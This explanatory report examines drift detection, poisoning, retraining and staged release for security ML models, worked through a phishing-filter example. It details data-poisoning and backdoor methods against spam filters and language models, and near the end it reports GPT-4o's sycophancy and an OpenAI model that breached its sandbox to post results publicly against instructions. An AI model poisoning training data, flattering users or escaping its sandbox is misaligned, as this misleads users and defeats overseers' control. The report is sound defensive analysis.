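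Testing smaller groups of traffic makes rare attacks easier to detect. Suppose the 4,000 extra phishing messages all come from newly registered domains, which normally send 20,000 messages a day, 10 per cent of them with high scores. The group's high-score share would rise to 25 per cent and its PSI to 0.16, above the lower alarm level but still below 0.2. arc42's *Fraud detection drift detected within 1 hour*, an example requirement for software designers, requires every drift alert to rank merchant categories, countries and payment methods by their own PSI. But testing more groups produces more false alarms. With 200 groups and a 1 per cent daily chance of a false alarm in each, the provider would get an average of two a day. An attacker can also spread messages over many groups.

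The provider can send known phishing messages through its own filter and measure the result immediately, because it already knows the right answers. If the filter normally catches 450 of 500 planted messages and one day catches 425, the drop is unlikely to be chance. This test would reveal a failed update or a poisoned model that no longer catches old attacks, but not a new kind of attack or a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the planted messages.

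Finally, the provider can wait for several signals to agree. arc42's alarm goes off only if the PSI reaches 0.2 in two successive 15-minute periods. If each period had a 1 per cent chance of a false reading, a single-period rule would give about one false alarm a day. Requiring two in a row would cut that to about one every three and a half months, provided the readings were independent. A real sale or holiday would still set off the alarm, because it lasts longer than half an hour. Requiring signals to agree also means missing more attacks. If two independent signals each catch 80 per cent of attacks, only 64 per cent of attacks set off both.

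Sadeghian and colleagues measured this trade-off. Their system retrains only if a drift test has raised an alarm, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has measurably fallen. On artificially altered data streams, it retrained before any real drift had begun one eighth to one third as often as a system that reacted to every alarm. But on most of those streams it had a lower overall score, which counted correct predictions and subtracted a penalty for each response. It also scored lower than a system that retrained more freely on a stream with corrupted data, which the team had chosen to show the value of caution. None of the streams included an attacker who would benefit from a hasty retraining, so the provider has more reason for caution than these scores suggest. The provider could act on a single signal when the response is easy to undo, such as quarantining messages, and require multiple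 signals to agree before it retrains.

### A trial that would settle the question

Most of the studies above used artificial drift, past data or stored files, and Meta's live test measured revenue. None measured how quickly people and monitoring tools together notice a real attacker amid natural change. The email provider could test this by having a red team run phishing campaigns against test mailboxes that the monitoring staff couldn't tell from real ones. The team would start the campaigns at secret, random times over several months that included holidays and sales. Some campaigns would send thousands of messages a day and others 50, and some of the attackers would know the alarm rules.

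The staff would have a fixed number of hours a day and would have to say when an attack had begun and whether each change was hostile. The provider would record the time from the first message to the alarm, the number of messages delivered by then, and how often staff mistook natural change for an attack. Thirty campaigns would give only a rough estimate. If staff caught 24 within a day, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 63 to 90 per cent. The small campaigns would matter most. If staff regularly caught those well before the seven-day labels arrived, the provider could rely on monitoring to trigger its updates. If they caught only the large ones, it would do better to spend the money on audits and on defences that don't depend on an alarm.

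## Does retraining remove more weaknesses than it adds?

As OpenSSF warns, frequent retraining gives attackers more chances to poison a model. For example, an email provider may use labels that phishers submit today to train the filter that screens their mail next week. Retraining can also do damage without an attack, for instance by undoing an earlier defence.

### How 101 emails disabled a spam filter

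In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the organisation always correctly labelled the attack emails as spam.

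SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Leaving out a small correction for rare words, the score is

score = (N_H × S_w) / (N_H × S_w + N_S × H_w)

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and S_w and H_w are the numbers of each that contain the word. A score near 1 points to spam. The attacker sends emails stuffed with tens of thousands of ordinary words, and once SpamBayes has trained on them as spam, those words count against legitimate mail.

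Suppose the training set holds 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and the word "plumbing" appears in ten of the legitimate emails and one of the spam emails. Training on 101 attack emails that contain the word raises its spam score from 0.09 to 0.91. For a common word that appears in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails, the same attack raises the score only from 0.09 to 0.23. Most of the damage therefore comes through less common words.

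Nelson and colleagues ran this attack on a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. They built the attack emails from the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When these emails made up 1 per cent of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail, and most users would have switched it off. The attack was larger than 1 per cent suggests because the emails were very long. At 2 per cent of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. A limit on email length would have made the attack much harder.

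A more focused attack needed less text. The attacker guessed words from one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sent spam containing them. Guessing 30 per cent of the words changed the classification of 60 per cent of the target emails, though the team tried only 20 targets.

SpamBayes is old and simple, and these attacks blocked good mail instead of letting bad mail through. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that attackers could get bad mail through if their emails were labelled legitimate. The phisher at the email provider can get that label, because users supply the labels.

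### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger training set protects language models by making each hostile example a smaller share of the data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more text, as is usual. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack worked if the model wrote normally until it met the trigger and gibberish afterwards.

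The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this gave it no extra protection.

Training a language model from scratch is very different from updating a mail filter each week. The team's fine-tuning experiments, in which an existing model trains further on a smaller dataset, are a closer comparison. In one, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German when the trigger appeared. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty to 90 examples would be about 0.1 per cent of a week's 70,000 labels.

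The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on how the engineers train the model. When the team lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, that number rose from 20 to 90. Later training on clean examples also helped. In a similar experiment with a Llama model, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. A filter that is retrained from its current weights might therefore lose an old backdoor, unless the phisher adds more poisoned examples every week. If the provider retrains from scratch on all its past labels, the poison stays in the training set.

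The range of 50 to 90 is a warning for the email provider rather than a forecast, because Souly and colleagues tested a different kind of model. They trained large language models to give a striking response to a rare phrase, whereas a phishing filter is usually smaller and gives only two answers. They also didn't show that a backdoor from the first stage of training survives realistic safety training, and in their small test, further training removed most of it. Still, the provider has good reason to count hostile labels as well as measure their share.

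### What a cap on labels achieves

Suppose a phisher controls 700 accounts and submits one label a day from each. Those accounts supply 4,900 of the week's 70,000 labels, or 7 per cent. If the provider accepts only one label per account per week, the phisher's total falls to 700, or about 1 per cent of the labels accepted. The cap is less effective if it also removes honest labels. If every honest user would otherwise label two messages a week, the cap would halve their contribution and the phisher's share would be about 2 per cent.

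A hostile share of one per cent may still be too high. The same share of messages disabled SpamBayes, and 700 labels is many times what the fine-tuning attacks needed. If users picked messages at random, a week's labels would include only about 70 real phishing messages, so 700 phishing messages labelled harmless would outnumber them ten to one. The provider should therefore consider the hostile share among similar messages rather than among all labels. It could cap the number of labels it accepts for any group of near-identical messages and for any group of accounts opened together.

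A patient phisher can stay under every cap. If the provider keeps old labels for training, nine accounts that each submit one label a week will have supplied 90 labels after ten weeks. Caps still make a fast attack harder, because the phisher would need about 4,900 accounts to get back to 7 per cent under the weekly cap.

### Quarantine, batch tests and a second filter

The provider can also quarantine new data until somebody has checked it. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on malware detection, describes detectors that set aside the files they are likely to misclassify so that an analyst can inspect them. Staff time limits how much can be checked. *CITADEL* (2025) cites estimates that an analyst can review about 80 samples a day, while over 300,000 new malicious Android samples appear each month, so reviewing them all would take about 125 analysts working every day. Emails are quicker to read, but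 at two minutes each, a day's 10,000 labels would still take 333 hours. The provider has time to check only the odd-looking emails and a random sample of the rest, and a phisher who submits a few ordinary-looking messages a week will usually avoid both checks.

Checking labels may not help even when analysts see the poisoned files. Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Windows malware classifier using 100 harmless, correctly labelled files, about 0.3 per cent of its training set. They altered at most 17 of the 2,381 properties the classifier measured.

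In a batch test, engineers train one model with the new data and one without it, compare them on trusted examples, and reject the data if it lowers accuracy. Nelson and colleagues applied this test to single emails and called it Reject On Negative Impact. They trained SpamBayes on 20 emails, with and without the suspect one, and tested it on 50 others, repeating this five times with different samples. On average, each dictionary email caused at least 6.8 new errors on legitimate mail, while each ordinary spam email caused at most 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every dictionary email without flagging any of the 120 ordinary spam emails.

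One email has a large effect on a training set of 20 but almost none on a set of 70,000, so the provider would have to test labels in groups. Grouping them by source, such as all accounts opened in the same week, would let the provider reject a hostile group and keep everyone else's labels. The test would also reject some honest labels. For example, after a real change in customs rules, correct labels for the new parcel notices could lower accuracy on trusted messages from before the change.

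The test missed the focused attacks because the trusted emails didn't include the email the attacker wanted to block. It would also miss a backdoor, because nobody has put the trigger in the trusted set. Slow poisoning can also get through. Suppose the provider rejects a batch if the share of trusted phishing that the filter catches falls by more than one percentage point. A phisher who lowers that share by half a point a week passes every time, and after 20 weeks the share has fallen by ten points. The provider can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum for the share as well as a limit on how far it can fall each week.

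To look beyond the trusted set, the provider can run a second filter, trained without the new labels, on the same live mail. Analysts then read only the messages on which the two filters disagree. If there are 200 of these a day, reading them takes under seven hours. If the second filter is last week's version, it has already learned from earlier poison, so a slow attack produces few disagreements. A version from three months ago would show the whole change, but the disagreements would also reflect three months of legitimate learning. Neither version reveals a backdoor until a message with the trigger arrives.

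### Can engineers remove poison afterwards?

If poisoned data gets through all this, the provider may hope to undo its effects later with machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without those examples. Researchers developed unlearning mainly for privacy, where a company knows exactly whose data it has to delete, but after a poisoning attack the provider seldom knows which examples to remove.

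*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that if engineers find only some of the poisoned examples, even retraining from scratch fails to remove the backdoor, because the remaining examples put it back. Suppose the email provider identifies 600 of the 700 hostile accounts and deletes their labels. Under the weekly cap, the other 100 accounts still contribute 100 labels to that week's training set, slightly more than the fine-tuning attacks needed.

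Schoepf and Foster's method tries to remove a backdoor using only the poison that engineers have found. They report that unlearning with this method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41 per cent, compared with 5.68 per cent for the earlier method it builds on. But unlearning is unreliable even when engineers have found all the poison. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on an image classifier, assuming that the classifier's owners had already identified the poisoned data. How well the methods worked varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method failed to preserve the classifier's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

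Attackers can also target the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data designed to slow down later unlearning, which raises the provider's computing costs. The provider would do better to use its lineage records to find a filter from before the poisoning and roll back to it. It would lose some of what the filter had since learned from legitimate data, but it wouldn't have to trust that an unlearning method had worked.

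### When retraining undoes an earlier defence

The clearest evidence on the other losses comes from Android malware. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) built a program that learns to disguise malicious apps by adding pieces of code from harmless ones. They used it to attack seven kinds of detector over three years of apps, and also trained the detectors on the disguised malware to harden them.

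The table compares five ways of maintaining the detectors. Each monthly retraining used 400 newly labelled apps. The F1 score covers ordinary apps over all three years, and the last column gives the success rate of attackers with full access to the detector's scores.

| Maintenance | F1 over three years | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly retraining on new apps | 49.8 | 98.2% |
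| Hardening once, at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening once, then monthly retraining on new apps | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly retraining on new apps and disguised malware | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Retraining on new apps nearly doubled the F1 score but did almost nothing against the attacks, because the new apps included no examples of those attacks. It also weakened detectors the team had already hardened, raising the attack success rate from 0.1 to 19.4 per cent. Adding disguised malware to the monthly training data prevented nearly all of that damage and kept F1 within a point of the best score. The email provider should therefore include old attacks in every training set, alongside the latest week's labels. Sangfor's guardrail, which must pass a test on earlier threats at every release, also lost very little of its ability to detect them.

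The attackers in the table learned their methods at the start and never changed them, so the low success rates are too optimistic. In a separate test, attackers who trained with full access to the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9 per cent of the time.

Training on one attack can also leave a model open to others. McFadden and colleagues hardened a second set of detectors with an older attack program, which tends to reuse a small number of tricks. That program then succeeded 36 per cent of the time, while the team's own attack program succeeded 62 per cent of the time. For one kind of detector, the rates were 8 and 77 per cent. The choice of code pieces mattered even more. When the team hardened detectors using half of the available pieces, attackers succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time if limited to the same half and 91.3 per cent if they could use all the pieces. A phisher who switches from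 parcel notices to tax refunds is doing something similar, although the words of an email don't behave exactly like pieces of code.

Hardening also caused new errors on ordinary apps. In the first month, the average F1 score fell from 80.4 to 74.8, and one detector's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years, the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals, possibly because the disguised malware made their training data more varied. A mail filter can tolerate less of this kind of loss, since a rise of only 0.1 percentage points in its false positive rate would block another 999 harmless messages a day.

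### A frozen model also decays

Supporters of retraining can reply that leaving a model alone doesn't keep it safe, because attackers can keep studying it for as long as it stays in use. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and keep changing them until no scanner reacts. McFadden and colleagues also tested their attack on newer malware. With 20 tries and only the detector's verdicts to learn from, it got 79 per cent of malware from the year after training past the detectors, 89 per cent from two years after and 95 per cent from three years after.

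Retraining doesn't always stop a detector's performance from declining. In *MARD* (2026), Android detectors with a fixed set of measurements held up in 2017 and 2018, but their performance dropped sharply from 2019. A regularly updated detector kept an F1 score of about 90 until 2019, but had fallen to 71 by 2021. *MARD* presents a rival detector that scored above 84 throughout, which gave the researchers a reason to stress the others' failures.

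*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) found a similar limit in tools that look for malicious packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code. One detector had trained on more recent packages than an older tool, yet it showed the same decline, from 90 to 66 per cent. Malicious packages had come to resemble harmless ones in the properties these tools measure, and training on newer examples of the same properties couldn't separate them. The only tool that recovered did so because its developers updated its rules. If the wording of phishing messages becomes indistinguishable from that of ordinary mail, the email provider will likewise need new inputs, such as the age of a linked website.

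The strongest case for a frozen model comes from *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026). Its detector kept its detection rate for nine months without retraining, and caught 91.6 per cent of malware in the month when a comparison system did worst. However, those nine months fell within the period covered by the training data of its underlying models, which may have helped. The detector caught only 55 per cent of malware from a different source. The paper's remedy is to reset only the alarm threshold for each new source, which gives an attacker much less to poison than full retraining does.

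A provider can also retrain less often if its model ages more slowly. *TIF* (2025) trains Android detectors to rely on patterns that stay stable over time. In their first year, these detectors performed almost as well as detectors retrained monthly, without any new labels. Their performance still declined in later years, but according to the paper, periodic retraining should keep the loss manageable. Releasing the phishing filter monthly instead of weekly would give the provider more time to check each batch of labels, but it would also give phishers longer to adapt to an unchanged filter.

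Overall, the malware results favour retraining on a mix of old attacks and new data over freezing a model or retraining it on new data alone. They don't establish whether the email provider should retrain this way, because none of these long-run studies let attackers change their methods and poison the training data at the same time.

### A trial of frozen and retrained filters

The provider could run that trial itself with three groups of test mailboxes, each with its own filter. One filter would stay frozen, another would retrain weekly on all user labels, and the third would retrain weekly with old attacks in the training data, label caps and batch tests. All three would start from the same model and use the same detectors.

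Each filter would need its own red teams. If the provider ran the frozen filter silently beside the live one, attackers would adapt only to the live filter, and the frozen one would look better than it is. Half the teams would only send messages and watch which ones arrived. The others could also open accounts, submit labels and try to plant a backdoor. Every team would get the same money and time, and the staff who run the filters wouldn't know which accounts were hostile. The provider would copy genuine users' labels into each group so that the mix of labels resembled real use.

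The provider would measure how much phishing arrived, how much harmless mail each filter blocked, how well each still caught old attacks, and how many staff hours each took. Distinguishing a 90 per cent catch rate from an 88 per cent one takes about 3,800 independent attacks per filter. Messages from one campaign aren't independent, so the number of campaigns and teams would matter more than the number of messages. The trial should last at least six months, because a frozen filter will look best in its first few weeks.

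If both retrained filters beat the frozen one even against the teams that submit labels, the provider should keep retraining weekly. If the filter that trains on all labels beats the frozen one only against the teams that can't submit labels, poisoning is cancelling out the benefit of retraining, and the results for the filter with caps and batch tests will show whether those defences restore it. If the frozen filter does best against the poisoning teams, the provider should stop training on user labels and use only messages its own analysts have confirmed.

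## How fast can an update be released safely?

Retraining is the slowest of six changes the email provider can make when phishing gets past its filter. The quicker ones fix less, but they need less testing and are easier to undo. A team under attack will usually make a quick change first and rely on it while preparing a slower one.

### Six changes, from quickest to slowest

The times below are rough guesses for the email provider.

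| Change | Time | What it can fix | What to test | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | Minutes | Attacks from that account | Whether a real customer owns it | Unblock it and release the held mail |
| Change a threshold | An hour or two | Attacks that already score fairly high | How much more harmless mail it blocks | Restore the old number |
| Replace a detector | About a day | A new attack, given some examples | The new attack, earlier attacks and harmless mail | Reload the old detector |
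| Roll back the model | Minutes to a day | Faults that came with a recent release | Whether the old version works with today's data and software | Reinstall the newer version |
| Fine-tune the model | A few days | A weakness in the model itself | The whole model | Roll back |
| Retrain in full | A week or more | Poisoned training data or outdated inputs | The whole model and its data | Roll back |

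Blocking an account doesn't change the filter, so the phisher can send the same message from another account. Blocking can also hurt a customer whose account the phisher has stolen.

Lowering the filter's threshold helps if the new messages score just below it. Suppose the filter quarantines mail that scores above 0.90, and most of the new phishing scores between 0.80 and 0.90. Engineers can apply a threshold of 0.80 to yesterday's stored scores and see within minutes which messages it would have quarantined. If those include another 0.2 per cent of harmless mail, about 2,000 more harmless messages a day will be quarantined while the new threshold is in place, so the change should have an end date. If the phishing scores 0.05, a threshold low enough to catch it would quarantine too much harmless mail.

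A new detector can catch those low-scoring messages, and Sangfor's staff can build one in 16 to 24 hours. Rolling back the model is sometimes quicker, especially if the provider keeps last week's filter ready to run. But a rollback only helps if last week's filter was better, so it doesn't help against a campaign that neither version has seen.

Fine-tuning may leave the effects of earlier poisoning in place, whereas full retraining lets engineers leave out the poisoned data or give the filter new inputs. Undoing either update requires a rollback, which works only if the provider has kept the old version and everything it needs to run.

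### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the start of an attack until the fix covers all traffic. It has five parts:

exposure window = time to detect + diagnose + build + test + roll out

Suppose a new campaign gets 400 phishing messages a day past the filter. The table gives invented times for three of the fixes. In this example, each one stops the campaign completely once it covers all traffic.

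| | Threshold change | New detector | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 day |
| Build | 10 minutes | 10 hours | 3 days |
| Test | 50 minutes | 6 hours | 2 days |
| Roll out | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Total after detection | 2 hours | 1 day | 9 days |
| Phishing delivered after detection | 33 | 400 | 3,600 |
| Phishing delivered with a seven-day wait for labels | 2,833 | 3,200 | 6,400 |

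If the provider learns of the campaign only from confirmed labels, the seven-day wait adds 2,800 messages to every column. Even the two-hour threshold change leaves 2,833 phishing messages in people's mailboxes. If an analyst spots the campaign after one day and the team builds a detector, the total is 800. Cutting detection from seven days to one prevents 2,400 messages, while using the threshold change instead of the detector prevents only 367. A team that can build a detector in one day should therefore spend its next month on noticing attacks sooner, while a team that can only retrain has more to gain from a faster fix.

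Real fixes are partial, which is a reason to use several in turn. Suppose the threshold change stops half the campaign, the detector stops 90 per cent and the retrained filter stops all of it. If work on all three starts when the campaign is detected, 33 messages get through in the first two hours, 183 in the rest of the first day and 320 over the next eight days, about 537 in total. Without the threshold change, the total would be 720.

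The threshold change thus prevents 183 deliveries. In the 22 hours before the detector replaces it, it also quarantines about 1,800 harmless messages, about ten for each phishing message it stops. That trade-off is reasonable if the campaign steals from bank accounts, but probably not if it sells fake vitamins.

### Where the time went at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network to react quickly when bots change their behaviour.

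On 18 November 2025 this file caused an outage (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions, not an attack, had filled the file with duplicate rows. The software that read it had a limit of 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in normal use, and crashed when the file exceeded that limit.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:28 | First errors reach customers | |
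| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem | 3 |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the cause | 126 |
| 14:24 | They stop new files and finish testing an old one | 47 |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide | 6 |

Detection and rollout together took nine of the 182 minutes. Diagnosis took more than two hours, partly because the symptoms were misleading. Only some of the database servers had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected a large attack. The company's status page, which runs on third-party servers, happened to go down as well.

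So a very fast release system did little to shorten this outage, because nobody knew what to release. A list of recent changes next to the error chart would probably have helped. Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it now requires a company-wide log of changes.

Some engineers also lost time because the company's own security systems kept them from the tools they needed, according to *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan Cloudflare published that December. The company has since built backup ways into 18 key services and rehearsed using them with more than 200 staff in April 2026. The email provider could hold a smaller drill to check that whoever is on duty at 3 a.m. can reinstall last week's filter.

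### Testing an update on live mail

In a shadow run, the new version reads the same live messages as the old one, but its verdicts have no effect. Engineers look at the messages on which their verdicts differ. Anthropic tested its 2026 detectors this way for a month. A shadow run shows how a new filter handles current mail and whether it is fast enough, without risking anyone's messages. It can't show how phishers or users would react to the new verdicts, because neither group sees those verdicts.

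Shadow mode also takes time, and in the example another 400 phishing messages get through each day it runs. For an urgent fix, the provider could instead replay yesterday's stored mail in an hour, then go straight to a very small release.

A shadow run has to be isolated enough that it can't break the live system. Cloudflare's firewall, which blocks malicious web requests, has a set of test rules that the company evaluates before releasing them to customers. On 5 December 2025, while rushing out protection against a newly disclosed software flaw, engineers found that an internal tool for testing the firewall couldn't handle the change, so they switched the tool off. The protection was being released gradually, but the change that switched off the tool reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the off switch triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for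 years, affecting about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic for some 25 minutes. Staff had used the switch many times, but never on this type of rule.

### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

In a staged rollout, the provider first releases an update to a small share of traffic and increases that share only if the measurements stay good. Cloudflare already did this for software. Its own employees got a new version first, then a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. Each team had to define failure in advance, and a failed stage triggered an automatic rollback. But the company exempted configuration, including the bot model's file, because speed seemed more important there.

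CrowdStrike had made a similar exception for some updates to its Falcon sensor, a security program that runs on customers' computers. The sensor's machine-learning models arrive with new versions of the program, which CrowdStrike tests on its own machines and then with early adopters. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, the company sends out small files of hand-written patterns that describe suspicious behaviour. In July 2024 these files went to customers after an automatic check, without a staged rollout.

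According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the check, which assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values for comparison, and the sensor, which supplied 20. Earlier files had worked for months, but that was weak evidence that the new file was safe, because none of them used the last value. The new file did, and the sensor crashed when it tried to read the missing value. Running the new file on a few real computers first would have revealed the fault.

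Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others were stuck restarting, and recovery took well over a week. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that just over 97 per cent of sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, close to the normal level. Similarly, if a faulty filter at the email provider deleted harmless mail instead of quarantining it, reinstalling the old filter wouldn't bring the mail back.

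CrowdStrike has since added stages for these files, with a waiting period after each one, and lets customers decide when to receive them. Cloudflare has done the same for configuration. In its November report, Cloudflare said it was critical to send out the bot file frequently and rapidly, but a month later it concluded that near-instant changes to the whole network are rarely necessary. These statements are compatible, since a company can release a file every five minutes and still hold each version at the first stage for a few minutes.

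For the email provider, the delay depends on how long each stage lasts. Suppose a new detector would stop the whole campaign. If it covers 1 per cent of mail for six hours, 10 per cent for the next six and half for the next twelve, 289 more phishing messages get through than with an instant release. If it covers 1 per cent for 15 minutes and 10 per cent for the next 15 before going to everyone, eight more get through.

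The provider gets a lot of protection in exchange for those eight messages. Suppose the new detector has a fault and blocks 5 per cent of harmless mail. In 15 minutes at 1 per cent of traffic, it would read about 104 messages and wrongly block five. A good detector would seldom wrongly block any, so five is enough to stop the rollout. If the provider had released the faulty detector to everyone and taken an hour to react, the detector would have blocked about 2,080 harmless messages.

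The same short stage provides almost no information about missed phishing, because one per cent of traffic contains only about ten phishing messages a day, or one every two and a half hours. The provider would have to test the catch rate separately, for example with planted phishing messages.

Rollback can be automatic when the failure is clear, such as a crash or a filter that takes ten seconds per message. A rise in blocked mail is harder to interpret, because a good new detector also blocks more mail when it starts to catch a phishing campaign. If that rise triggered an automatic rollback, a phisher could flood mailboxes with obvious junk until the provider withdrew the detector that was stopping the real attack. When blocked mail rises, someone should therefore read a sample of the blocked messages before undoing a security fix, and the update can stay at its current stage in the meantime.

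The provider also has to decide what happens to mail if an update won't load. Cloudflare's systems now keep using the last good configuration where possible, which the company calls failing stale. If there is none, each service either lets traffic through unchecked (failing open) or stops it (failing closed). For the email provider, an hour of failing open would deliver about 42 phishing messages, and an hour of failing closed would delay some 41,700 messages, nearly all harmless. Most people can wait an hour for email, so a short delay seems the better choice, provided the mail is held rather than rejected.

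### When a rollback restores an old weakness

Rolling back a filter discards everything it has learned since the older version. Suppose this week's filter learned from poisoned labels and lets through 400 phishing messages a day. If last week's filter is clean, the provider loses little by going back to it. But if the poisoning began two months ago, the last clean filter is two months old and may miss three campaigns that later versions had learned to catch. If each of those campaigns still sends 50 messages a day, the rollback cuts missed messages from 400 a day to 150, but phishers who remember what used to work will soon send more.

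The older version may have the same fault as the newer one. During the November outage, Cloudflare moved two services to an earlier version of its traffic-handling software. The bad file still caused trouble there, though less than on the newer one. Requests didn't fail, but every visitor got a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people.

A team can prepare for this by recording each version's known weaknesses in the model registry, next to its signature. Because old signatures stay valid, the deployment system also needs a list of versions that nobody may reinstall without a second approval. When the provider rolls back the filter, it should keep its newest detectors running, after checking that they work with the older version. In the example, detectors for the three old campaigns could catch most of the 150 messages until a cleanly retrained filter is ready.

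### Faults that release tests don't measure

Releasing an update in stages gives engineers time to catch problems, but only those they measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had passed tests including automated evaluations, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. None of these tests tracked sycophancy. The users in the trial liked the model, which is unsurprising when the fault is excessive agreement. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

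The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the harm within hours. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The fault lasted about five days, and roughly three of them passed before OpenAI acted. As in the phishing calculation, a quick partial fix was followed by a slower complete one, and recognising the problem took most of the time.

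OpenAI also thinks that several changes may have combined to cause the fault, though each had looked good alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The email provider should therefore test the exact combination of changes it plans to release. A new filter and a lower threshold may each block an acceptable amount of harmless mail but block too much together.

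OpenAI now treats such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics are good. This rule will delay some harmless updates. The provider might keep it for ordinary weekly releases but release an emergency security fix despite a vague worry, if the fix is easy to undo.

A limited release is easier to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model did things that OpenAI's tests before release had not covered. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only on an internal chat service, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website.

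OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep to its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has checked it. Engineers then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

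The replay is a sensible minimum before a paused model returns, but it is a lenient test because OpenAI built its safeguards in response to incidents like those it replayed, and a model may misbehave differently next time. The company doesn't say how long the pause lasted. Pausing was also a far easier decision than it would be for a public service. The email provider would need a fallback filter before it could pause its main one, because a million messages would still arrive each day.

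### Legal limits on changing a model in use

Some companies also have to consider the law before they update a model. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in critical infrastructure. An ordinary phishing filter probably isn't high-risk, but some other models that need frequent retraining are.

The provider of a high-risk system must first put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment for a substantial modification, according to the European Commission's published text, which predates a July 2026 law that changed parts of the article. Under *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, a change is substantial if it may affect compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A new software architecture is one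 of the recital's examples.

Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and described them in the technical documentation. With a good plan, the provider of a job-screening tool that is retrained weekly could need one assessment instead of 52 a year. The provider would have to specify in the plan what data the tool will learn from and how far its performance may change. For most types of stand-alone high-risk system, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it needn't wait for an outside body if a new one is required.

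It is unclear whether several of the quick fixes count as substantial modifications. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, discusses a company that uses AI to rank job applicants. It treats routine retraining on recent applications, a lower cut-off for the shortlist and a newer underlying model from the supplier as grey areas. Changing the cut-off takes minutes and alters no code or weights, yet it can change who gets an interview. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave the project support or input, and they have an interest in flexible rules. But the uncertainty is real, because the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation when CERRE published the paper in June.

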